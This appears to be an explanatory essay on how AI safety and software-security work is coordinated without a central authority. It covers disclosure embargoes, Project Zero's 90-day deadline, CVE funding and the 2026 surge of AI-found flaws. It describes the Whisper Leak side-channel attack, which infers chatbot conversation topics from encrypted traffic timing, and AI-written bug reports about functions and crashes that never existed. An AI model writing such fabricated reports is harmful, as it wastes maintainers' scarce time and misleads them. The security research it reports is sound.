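# How AI safety work is coordinated when nobody is in charge

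## What it means to coordinate without an authority

Academics, hobbyists, security researchers and engineers at rival companies find many of the dangerous flaws that an AI system's developer misses. They also write much of the test software, keep the databases of past failures and warn others when something goes wrong. This work depends on informal coordination, which means that independent parties fit their actions together through norms, shared tools or example, without a common authority to direct them.

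One example is a privacy leak that two Microsoft researchers found in 2025. Chatbots usually send an answer over the internet in pieces, as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each piece or the time between pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on those sizes and timings to see whether an eavesdropper, such as an internet provider, could tell that a user was asking about the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models from many companies. For 17 of them, they projected that the eavesdropper could pick out 5 to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with essentially no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

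No office was responsible for receiving the report on behalf of every affected company, and the two researchers had no power to make any company act on it. They wrote to the companies in June 2025 and held back publication until November. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft put countermeasures in place. Other companies declined or never replied.

Security researchers call this procedure coordinated disclosure. The finder first privately tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes later, usually by a set date. The months in between are called an embargo. During an embargo, someone else may independently find the same flaw, which is called rediscovery. That was a real risk here because four other teams had already described related leaks in chatbot traffic.

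McDonald and Bar Or at least knew whom to write to. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who propose a common reporting form in *FLARE-AI*, describe AI researchers who asked them where to report flaws that involved several developers. The answer was often several places, each with its own form. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness, so a flaw reported to one company may never reach the others.

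An AI flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or use policy, whether or not it has caused harm. A vulnerability is a weakness in software that an attacker could use. An incident is an event that has caused harm or broken a policy. The chatbot leak was a flaw and a vulnerability but not an incident, because McDonald and Bar Or demonstrated the attack on their own traffic.

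### Agreeing and paying

Two quite different things can go wrong when nobody is in charge, and a remedy for one is often useless for the other.

Suppose two labs would both gain from using the same form for flaw reports, and two decent forms exist. Each cell in the table below lists Lab 1's payoff first and Lab 2's second. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Lab 2 uses form A | Lab 2 uses form B |
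|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 uses form A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lab 1 uses form B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a coordination game. Each lab wants to do whatever the other does, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both use form A and one where both use form B. Once both labs use form A, nobody needs to enforce it, because a lab that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Agreeing on a form in the first place is harder, since nothing in the table favours A over B. It is harder still if each lab has already built its systems around a different form. The matching cells might then read 3, 2 and 2, 3. Both labs would still rather agree, but each has a reason to hold out for its own form.

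Suppose the labs want a shared set of safety tests. A lab that contributes gives up 3, and each contribution is worth 2 to every lab, including those that contribute nothing.

| | Lab 2 contributes | Lab 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 contributes** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Lab 1 does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Lab 1 does better by 1 if it holds back, whatever Lab 2 does. The same is true of Lab 2, so both hold back and get 0 when they could each have had 1. Economists call the tests a public good because one lab's use takes nothing from another's, and nobody can easily exclude labs that didn't contribute. The waste grows with the number of labs. If ten labs all contribute, each gets 17 (ten contributions worth 2, minus the 3 it puts in), but a lab that quits alone gets 18. Unlike in the first table, an agreement here is not self-enforcing, because each lab gains by breaking it.

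Real cases combine coordination games and public-good problems. Choosing a common reporting form is mostly a coordination game, but paying people to read the reports is a public-good problem. It is easy to publish a standard when the missing piece was money for staff. Some public goods need only one generous contributor, while others fail if any party holds back.

### Five means of coordination

The economist Thomas Schelling took up the first problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asking how people coordinate when they cannot talk, like a couple who lose each other in a department store with no agreed place to meet. In his best-known example, people have to meet a partner in New York without having agreed on a place or time. As the American Economic Association retells it, they would wait under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point.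 Each person chooses it because they expect the other to think of it too, even if it is not the best place to meet.

Game theorists long neglected focal points, which are awkward for them because swapping the labels A and B in the first table leaves the game unchanged. Whatever makes one option stand out must therefore lie outside the payoffs. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, divides later theories into those about how players reason from the way their options are described and those about how players adapt to one another over time. AI safety work has examples of both. A round number of days makes a natural disclosure deadline because of how it sounds. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models, can become the obvious choice because everyone used it last year. But a focal point doesn't solve the problem in the second table, because people may all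 know which test suite to use and still not pay for its upkeep.

People can also coordinate through a shared artefact, a thing that they all work on. A programmer opens a common project, sees what is missing, adds it and leaves the changed project for the next person, whom they may never talk to. In the best-known account of why this works, *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler (2002) called it commons-based peer production and set out three requirements. The work must split into pieces that people can make independently. Most of the pieces must be small, so that a weak motive is enough to get one done. Checking the pieces and putting them together must take little effort. He thought novels would be hard to produce this way. In one example that did work, tens of thousands of volunteers mapped craters on Mars in five-minute stints, and software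 averaged their marks so that careless ones had little effect.

Benkler also answered the problem in the second table by pointing out that contributors differ. Someone who enjoys the work, or needs the tool anyway, may lose only 1 by contributing where others lose 3. Since they gain 2 from their own contribution, they are better off contributing whatever anyone else does. A larger crowd contains more such people, and it can support many free riders as long as enough contributors remain, because copying information does not use it up.

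Checking contributions is the weak point. Benkler accepted that it often brings back a little hierarchy, as in the Linux operating system, where a few developers review what the others send in. These reviewers are called maintainers, and they decide, often without pay, which changes enter an open-source project. Attacking a chatbot is easy to split into small independent pieces, but triage, which means deciding which reports are real, which are serious and which to handle first, is much harder to split. Triage also takes up readers' time, which is scarce, and an hour a maintainer spends on a worthless report can't be spent on anything else. Benkler's argument that information production has no problem of dividing up a scarce resource, because information is not scarce once it exists, therefore applies to the reports but not to the time spent reading them.

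Reputation is the motive people mention most often. A researcher who gets credit for finding a serious flaw may get a job as a result, and a company that treats researchers badly may stop hearing from them. Benkler was cautious about how much this explains, because two of the most successful free-software organisations of the time, the Apache project and the Free Software Foundation, did not publish the names of individual contributors. Reputation probably matters more for deciding whom to trust than for getting the work done.

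People without authority can also make threats. A researcher who finds a security flaw can announce that they will publish the details on a certain date, whether or not the company has fixed it. A programmer who is unhappy with an open-source project can threaten to copy the code and start a rival version. Both threats are crude, because publishing the details also informs attackers, and a threat to leave only works on people who need the programmer to stay.

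Finally, there are conveners, who can invite others to take part but can't order them to. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, for instance, helps software makers handle vulnerabilities that affect several of them. A convener like this holds the contact list and can keep a secret among competitors, but it has influence only as long as the others keep responding.

### What the study of commons adds

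The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades studying how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. They often avoided ruining these resources without a government or private owner in control, contrary to what standard theory predicted. In one of her group's comparisons, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well. In Nepal, where the group built a database of 229 systems, farmer-run systems tended to do better than government-run ones on upkeep, water supply and harvests.

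Ostrom looked for particular rules that explained success and gave up, because the rules varied too much from place to place. She found that the lasting systems shared more general features. They clearly defined who could use the resource. Most users had a say in the rules, and the monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders. Users could settle disputes cheaply, and governments let them make their own rules. In a later review of more than 100 studies, about two thirds supported this list.

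Her laboratory work helps separate the effects of talk and punishment. Eight players divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool that paid less per token as players put more in. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the pool. Game theory predicted 64, and players who could not talk put in even more than that. When they could talk face to face, returns rose a lot, even though their promises were not binding. When they could fine one another but not talk, they fined so heavily that the fines cancelled out the gains. Groups that talked first and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90% of the possible return after subtracting the fines. This suggests that a threat to publish will work better between people who already talk to each other.

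These findings may apply only partly to AI. Farmers on a canal know one another and can see who is taking water, but anyone with an internet connection can attack a chatbot, often under a pseudonym. Benkler wrote that studies of fairly closed groups do not fully explain projects that are open to everyone. The leading AI companies look more like Ostrom's farmers because they are few and in regular contact. But they are also competitors, and much of what a monitor would want to see is a trade secret.

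### Hidden leaders

Ostrom's successful groups had rules that their members could name. *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (Freeman, 1972) describes what happens in groups that claim to have none. Jo Freeman, an American feminist writer, drew on the women's liberation movement, where many groups refused on principle to have leaders. She argued that every group has a structure, and that if the members do not choose one, it forms from their friendships. Friends talk between meetings, listen to each other more closely and settle matters before the others hear of them. They may not intend to take over, but because nobody appointed them, nobody can remove them, and newcomers cannot find out how decisions are made.

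Freeman allowed that groups without formal structure sometimes work well when they have a narrow task, they are small and alike in background, everyone talks constantly, and no member's skills are indispensable. Cathy Levine's reply, *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974), published in the magazine *Black Rose*, called Freeman's essay destructive and defended the leaderless group as a deliberate strategy. The two don't disagree much about a dozen friends with one job. AI safety work is much larger than that, and it depends on rare skills. Few people can judge whether a chatbot's answer would really help someone make a biological weapon, and those few are hard to replace or overrule.

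### Who takes part, and who has leverage

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 people from 32 organisations to design their form, and the list is a reasonable guide to who is involved in coordination. Fourteen were academics, the largest group. Nine worked for AI developers, including frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Six came from databases of AI incidents and risks, five from safety organisations and three from companies that run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for valid flaw reports. Four came from coordination bodies such as CERT and MITRE, a non-profit that runs the CVE system, the shared public numbering of software vulnerabilities. The remaining eight came from bodies such as the OECD and the research institute RAND.

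Many of these people also do red teaming, deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Others write benchmarks and worry about contamination, which happens when test questions or answers leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. The list has no separate category for funders or for the people who maintain evaluation harnesses, the software that runs repeatable tests on models and scores the answers.

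None of these parties can give orders to the rest, but they are far from equal. Freeman warned that a member with a monopoly over something the group needs can gain undue influence, and her example was a printing press owned by somebody's husband. In AI safety, the equivalent is access to models. A researcher who wants to study an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, needs the lab's permission. The lab picks the testers, sets the terms and decides whether to offer safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith. It can influence findings without asking anyone to soften them, because testers know it decides whom to invite next. This matters most for frontier risks, the possible large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Outsiders cannot study these risks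 well using only the models labs sell to the public.

Funders cannot tell a volunteer what to work on, but they have a quieter kind of leverage because they can pay for one test suite and let another go out of date. Platform owners have leverage through design, since whoever writes the reporting form decides what counts as a flaw. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their own categories reflect particular views of risk that others may dispute. Their co-authors include staff of Google, Hugging Face and CERT, which all helped develop the system as prospective recipients of its reports. Involving them is probably the only way to get such a form adopted, but it is also how Freeman's informal elites arise, with people who already know each other making the decisions. The person who finds a flaw still has some control, because the form's code is open and the finder chooses who receives the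 report.

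## The 90-day deadline for fixing software flaws

Security researchers learned to use their control over when a report is published long before chatbots existed. Many now give a software maker 90 days to release a fix, then publish the details whether or not the fix is ready. No law sets this period. Researchers settled on it after two decades of argument with the companies whose products they examined.

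### From mailing lists to fixed dates

Around 1990, someone who found a software flaw could report it to the vendor (the company that made the software) or to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). The Pentagon's research agency had set up CERT/CC in 1988, after a self-copying program disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. CERT/CC passed reports to vendors and normally waited for a fix before it warned the public. Vendors had no deadline, and some took years.

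In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where members posted software flaws in full, often with working attack code. Supporters called this full disclosure. It helped system administrators protect their own machines and made flaws much harder for vendors to ignore, but attackers also subscribed to the list.

The first written policies were compromises. In 2000 a researcher who went by Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which gave a vendor five working days to answer a report. If the vendor didn't reply, the finder could publish, but a vendor that kept in touch could expect more time. Later that year CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch (an update that fixes the flaw) existed. Vendors were unhappy with researchers in general. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued in *It's Time to End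 Information Anarchy* (2001) that people who published attack code had provided the blueprints for that year's worms.

For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose when a flaw would be published, as vendors preferred. Google Project Zero (2019) described the results as not particularly compelling, since many fixes took over six months and some never came. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, and the team gave every vendor the same 90 days to fix a flaw.

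The policy soon led to a dispute with Microsoft, which asked Project Zero to hold back a Windows flaw until its scheduled patches came out on 13 January 2015. Project Zero published two days before that, and Microsoft complained publicly. The following month, Google (2015) revised the policy after outside criticism, giving vendors up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready. Outsiders had influenced the policy, much as most users had a say in the rules of Ostrom's lasting commons, although Google kept the final decision.

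There is no economic reason to choose exactly 90 days. In 2021 Tim Willis of Project Zero announced that the team intended to shorten the period in the near future (Willis 2021). The reports it sent to Apple on 30 October 2026 still had a 90-day deadline, 28 January 2027. The number has probably become a focal point in Schelling's sense, and changing it would reopen an argument that most people are glad to have finished. Governments have also taken up the wider practice of vulnerability disclosure. In July 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (Jamison 2026) reported joint guidance by agencies in the US, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands.

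### How a disclosure works today

A Project Zero researcher who finds a flaw writes a technical description and sends it, with the deadline, to whoever has to write the fix. Within about a week, the team publishes a short notice with the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days run out, but it keeps the flaw itself secret.

The vendor checks the report, writes a patch, tests it and releases it. Google Project Zero's researchers often suggest the patch or check the vendor's version, because a first attempt sometimes fails to fix the flaw or creates another one. The date of the patch determines when Project Zero publishes the details. The first two rows below are examples from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, and the others follow from its rules.

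| When the vendor releases a patch | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| Day 47 | Day 77 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 |
| Day 100, after Project Zero grants extra time | Day 120 |
| Not by day 90, with no extra time | Day 90 |

If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, with up to three more if a patch is nearly ready. Users still get 30 days to update if the vendor meets the short deadline. If the vendor refuses to fix the flaw, Project Zero ends the embargo and publishes the report with its own assessment of the refusal.

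Project Zero waits the extra 30 days because a patch helps only people who install it. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed, so releasing a patch reveals much about the flaw. In 2020 Project Zero tried publishing everything on day 90, however early the patch came. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy* listed more thorough patches and wider adoption among the aims. Under that rule, a vendor that patched on day 20 gave its users 70 days to update, while one that patched on day 89 gave them one. The 2021 rule gives users 30 days in both cases.

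Project Zero added the early notice as a trial in July 2025, because fixes are often slow to pass from one company to another. A chip maker may repair its driver, the software that lets a phone use the chip, months before the phone's manufacturer includes the repair in an update. Willis called this delay the upstream patch gap. A manufacturer that sees the notice can at least ask the chip maker what fix to expect.

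In Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier expressed mixed feelings about the change. One concern is that Google competes with several of the companies it names. Willis accepted that some vendors would not welcome the attention, but argued that the notice gives attackers nothing they can use and that nobody should be alarmed to learn that complex software contains a flaw.

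### Why vendors comply

Suppose a vendor saves 10 by leaving a flaw alone, because its engineers can work on something else. If someone publishes the flaw before there is a patch, the vendor loses 50 in lost customers and emergency repairs. Let *p* be the chance of publication. Leaving the flaw alone then costs 50*p* on average, so the vendor does better to fix it when

50*p* > 10, or *p* > 20%.

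At a 10% chance of publication, the vendor's expected loss is 5, which is less than the 10 it saves by doing nothing. When the vendor chooses the publication date, *p* is low and depends mostly on rediscovery or a leak. A finder who sets a deadline and intends to keep it raises *p* to nearly 100%, so the vendor's expected loss rises to nearly 50, against the same saving of 10.

The finder can carry out this threat alone. Project Zero only has to change the access setting on a page, whereas a boycott needs thousands of customers and a lawsuit needs a court. But it does need a reputation for following through, because each exception gives the next vendor a reason to think *p* is lower than advertised. By July 2025 the team had published 95 flaws for which users had no patch. It counted ten extensions beyond its normal rules in 2,103 cases.

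A vendor left to itself tends to patch flaws slowly because many of the losses from an attack fall on its users. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this problem. In the model, a body acting for the public shortens the time a flaw is kept secret so that the vendor patches it faster. The paper also finds that a longer period does not always produce a better patch, which weakens the usual argument for giving vendors more time.

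A deadline works less well on vendors with little to lose. A vendor that would lose only 8 from publication won't spend 10 on a fix, even if publication is certain. A company that has stopped selling a cheap router may well be in that position. An unpaid maintainer may have no customers to lose and no spare hours to spend, so a deadline adds pressure without making it any easier to respond.

Publication also raises a moral objection, because the people it exposes are mostly users who did nothing wrong. Project Zero replies that publishing a few unpatched flaws makes little difference to attackers. Each report usually covers one of several flaws that an attacker would have to combine, and anyone skilled enough to do the rest could probably find another flaw. This argument is fairly convincing for the difficult flaws the team specialises in, but weaker for simple mistakes that take little further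 work to exploit, which Project Zero itself says attackers look out for. It also assumes that attacks will stay hard to build, and AI had badly weakened that assumption by 2026.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks on computers set up as bait. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. Flaws that were both public and patched attracted more attacks on average than secret ones. A patch alone therefore does not end the danger, and the weeks when users are still updating matter a great deal.

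### Do deadlines speed up patches?

By Project Zero's own count, vendors fix nearly all the flaws it reports before the deadline. The share was 97.7% in 2019 (Willis, 2020). The most recent long-run figure, from July 2025, is 96.9% for reports since February 2015.

That percentage includes the extra 14 days. Of the 1,927 reported flaws it covers, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period. They missed both deadlines for the other 60. In early 2015, Google reported that vendors had fixed 85% of a sample of 154 flaws within 90 days. That older sample left out flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so the two differ, but there is little sign here that vendors have become better at meeting the original 90-day deadline.

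Google Project Zero's public tracker gives rougher figures for 2026. By 3 November, it listed 57 reports from that year as closed, with a median time of 42 days, and six more were overdue. Quick fixes to recent reports make these figures look better, so a fairer measure counts only the 46 reports whose 90 days had run out. Vendors had closed 37 of those within 90 days and three more in the grace period, or 87% in total. The sample is small, and one of the six overdue reports, at Samsung, was only two days late. The other five concerned Google's own Pixel phones and Android system. Project Zero is evidently willing to embarrass its employer, but that has not made Google fix flaws quickly.

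Open-source projects did well on the same list. FreeType, which draws text on screens, closed four reports in four days or less, and the developers of the Linux kernel took between seven and 31 days to close each of five reports.

None of this shows what vendors would have done without a deadline. In Project Zero's before-and-after comparisons, one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years and another doubled how often it released security updates. But companies were spending more on security over those years for many other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. If an engineer fixes a flaw reported by Google before an equally serious one reported by a student, Project Zero's statistics improve, but users may be no safer.

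Better evidence comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public. Publication made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if 1% of the remaining vendors released a patch each day, half would have done so after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, it would take about 27 days.

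Open-source vendors were faster in that data too, and vendors responded more quickly to severe flaws. Severity is also the main difficulty in interpreting the result, because finders may be keener to publish a serious flaw that the vendor would have rushed to fix anyway. The researchers adjusted for severity and got consistent results from a second data set, which helps, but the comparison is still not an experiment. It also measured how vendors in the early 2000s responded to actual publication. A deadline is supposed to work before publication, through the threat of it, and there is no equally good estimate of that effect.

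Law may speed up patching in a way that a norm cannot. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, built a statistical model of patch timing using data from US government databases and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. Vendors also patched flaws that let an attacker read or alter data faster than flaws that only let an attacker knock a system offline.

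### Flaws that many vendors share

The threat to publish a flaw works best against one vendor that can fix it alone. When a dozen companies share a flaw, the first patch may reveal it to people who want to attack the other companies' customers. Everyone then has to wait for the slowest company, and the finder cannot punish that company by publishing without exposing the rest.

When several companies have the same flaw, competition can push each of them to patch it sooner. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. It separated the effect of direct rivals from that of companies in other markets with the same flaw, and found that both influenced how quickly a vendor patched. But competition doesn't make all the companies finish on the same day.

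In 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. When an internet provider's server looks up a name, it attaches a number from 0 to 65,535 to its query and accepts only a reply with the same number. An attacker could send forged replies and try to guess the number, but after a failed attempt the server would usually store the real answer, and the attacker had to wait before trying again. Kaminsky avoided the wait by requesting a series of made-up names, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each name gave him a new set of guesses, and one correct guess let him redirect the whole domain.

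Sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters on 31 March 2008 to agree on a response. Competing vendors released their patches together 99 days later, on 8 July. Luckily, the same defence worked in all their products. Each patched server would also send each question from a random port, one of the thousands of numbered channels a computer uses for connections, so that an attacker had to guess two numbers at once. The change made forgery harder in general without revealing Kaminsky's trick.

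Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate in public until his conference talk on 6 August, to give operators time to install the patches. Thirteen days later, on 21 July, Thomas Dullien, a researcher who had not been told the details, posted a largely correct guess, and a security company that knew them briefly published a confirmation. Attack code was circulating within days. The small group working on the fix had kept the secret, but the embargo broke once the whole profession knew there was a flaw to find.

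The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre were harder to fix within 90 days. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it throws the work away but leaves traces in its fast-access memory, which an attacker's program can use to infer passwords or other data it should not be able to read. Project Zero's Jann Horn reported the problem to the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. No single change was enough, and chip makers, operating-system developers, browser makers and cloud companies all had work to do. Project Zero let the embargo run for 216 days, the longest exception to the deadline on its list.

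The companies could not keep the secret that long. Researchers at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus found Meltdown independently. Linux developers, who work in public, had to make a large, hurried change to how the kernel separates its memory from that of other programs, and outsiders began to ask why. A comment from an AMD engineer in late December gave a strong hint. The technology site *The Register* published much of the story on 2 January 2018, and the companies made their announcement the next day, six days earlier than planned.

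The more serious complaint was about who had been told in advance. Intel had not warned the US government's computer emergency team, and CERT/CC learned of the flaws only when the public did. CERT/CC first advised replacing the processor, but soon withdrew that advice. Several smaller cloud companies and operating-system projects had little or no warning, although their users ran the same chips. Choosing privately whom to warn produces the hidden leadership that Freeman described, because the largest companies decided who else could prepare.

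By default, Project Zero now refuses to share reports with third parties, even those whose products a flaw affects. It says that sharing them has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include. The group that fixed Kaminsky's DNS flaw avoided most of these problems because it was small and the fix concealed the flaw. Processor makers had neither advantage in 2017, and there is no reason to expect that the companies affected by the next shared flaw will have them.

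### One set of numbers, one contract

These people also need to know that they are talking about the same flaw. Before 1999, each security company used its own names, so an administrator could not easily tell whether two warnings described the same problem. MITRE's CVE list solved this by giving each flaw a shared number, such as CVE-2008-1447 for Kaminsky's flaw. The list grew from 321 entries in 1999 to more than 300,000 (Rijo, 2026, *CVE*).

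MITRE could not number that many flaws by itself, so it authorises other organisations, often vendors, to assign numbers and write the records, usually for their own products. Bodies called roots oversee groups of these numbering authorities, and a finder with no suitable authority can go to MITRE as a last resort, as MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* explains. This splits the work into small pieces, as Benkler thought commons-based production should.

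The US government has always been the CVE programme's only funder, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out. Everyone else who uses CVE numbers therefore depends on one government's budget. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire on the 16th, according to Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract at the last minute. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the value of the contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months.

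The scare lasted about a day but set off a search for alternatives. The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* reports that a member of the CVE board announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the work, and that Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system. These are sensible precautions, but several competing systems could bring back the confusion of the 1990s. The Institute for Security and Technology instead proposed a common international catalogue, with other countries sharing the cost.

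CISA wanted to stay in charge of the CVE programme, and its *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to Lead the CVE Program* argued that private owners would face conflicts of interest. That may be so, but private ownership was not the only alternative, and the argument does not address the risk of relying on one government. By September 2025, board members were openly debating the programme's future with CISA, according to The Record's *Future of CVE Program in limbo*.

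The immediate danger had passed by early 2026. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, CVE had become a protected line in CISA's budget. Previously, it had competed for leftover money. The terms remain secret even from the programme's 24-member board, which mostly advises, while MITRE makes the final decisions.

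In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal in Congress to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August, officials were warning against rules that might stop the programme from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law could make the funding harder to cut, but the programme would still depend on a single funder.

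Volume is now the more pressing problem. The programme had published over 67,000 new CVE numbers in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cited a forecast of 96,000 for the full year, with AI-assisted research driving the increase. CISA published a plan that month for more accurate records and better governance. Experts interviewed for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) mostly liked its aims but doubted parts of it. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck wanted CISA to publish the quality measurements it could already make. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on software identifiers, said that a large and growing share of new CVE records do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form, so scanning tools cannot reliably match flaws to the programs a company runs.

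## The 2026 flood of software flaws found by AI

Finding a serious software flaw used to take an expert days or weeks. This kept the number of reports down without anyone having to limit it, and gave maintainers some reason to hope that nobody else would find the same flaw within 90 days. In 2026, language models made such flaws much easier to find, and both of these protections weakened within months.

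### From fake reports to accurate ones

The trouble began with reports of flaws that did not exist. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for moving data over the internet, with billions of installations. The project offered a bug bounty, a payment for reporting flaws, because looking for them took so much skilled labour. Once a chatbot could write a convincing report in seconds, the bounty also attracted people who had found nothing. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one such report, which placed the flaw in a function that did not exist and described a crash and a debugging session that had never happened. On 1 February 2026 Stenberg ended the bounty and left HackerOne, the platform that ran it.

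Fake reports became rare after that, but the reports kept coming. Most of the new ones described real bugs but often misjudged the security risk, because the models were much better at finding bugs than at judging whether an attacker could use them. In one way this was worse for the maintainers, who can quickly reject a report about an invented function but need hours or days to work out whether a real bug is harmful. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

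Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would take 1,780 hours, which is most of a working year for one engineer. Contrast Security put the labour cost of the review at $128,000, not including any fixes.

On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that the flood had made the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* reported. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. Secrecy made the duplication worse because researchers can't search a private list for earlier reports of a bug.

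OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet uses, had a similar experience. Its developers said in August that security reports and enquiries had risen from around nine a month to roughly 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). If each took four hours, the work would rise from 36 hours a month to 280, more than one full-time employee could handle. Stenberg's list of overloaded projects also includes Firefox, Python, Git and Wireshark.

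### Project Glasswing's backlog

The best public record of where reports get stuck comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released publicly, so they could look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

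A scan produces candidates, which are crashes or guesses that something is wrong. Anthropic passes some of them to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to maintainers. The table compares the figures Anthropic published on its dashboard in May with those in Anthropic (2026), from November. Both sets cover only open-source software.

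| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside firms checked | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reports that Anthropic sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reports among these with no outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
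| Flaws that maintainers patched | 97 | 629 |

Anthropic's dashboard misleadingly calls the 5,087 reports "disclosed". As Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, this means Anthropic has told the maintainers, not necessarily the public.

Between May and November, the number of reports grew by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the share of reports they answered fell from 91% to 71%.

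In May, only 75 of the 530 most serious flaws had patches. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons. Many reports had not reached their 90-day deadline, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who write patches had too much to do. By November, the May reports were all more than 160 days old, so the first reason no longer applied to them. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws in those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. The maximum is somewhat higher because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports. By comparison, vendors fixed 84.5% of Project Zero's reported flaws within 90 days, but most of those vendors had paid staff.

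Anthropic's backlog grew too. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of the reports to maintainers had gone through their checks. That leaves up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws that maintainers may not have heard about, compared with about 1,260 in May. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are real flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. The 90 days start when a maintainer receives the report, so unreported flaws have no deadline.

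### Counting the fixes

Critics have published much lower counts of Glasswing's fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number at 217 in November and called the project a staggering failure. Its author, Patrick Garrity, has also tracked 442 CVEs that he attributes to Anthropic. These figures and Anthropic's 629 measure different things.

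The 217 comes from a public ledger in which Anthropic lists findings it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text has not changed. Anthropic identifies the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, normally some weeks after a patch. A recent fix may therefore appear in the dashboard's total before it appears in the ledger.

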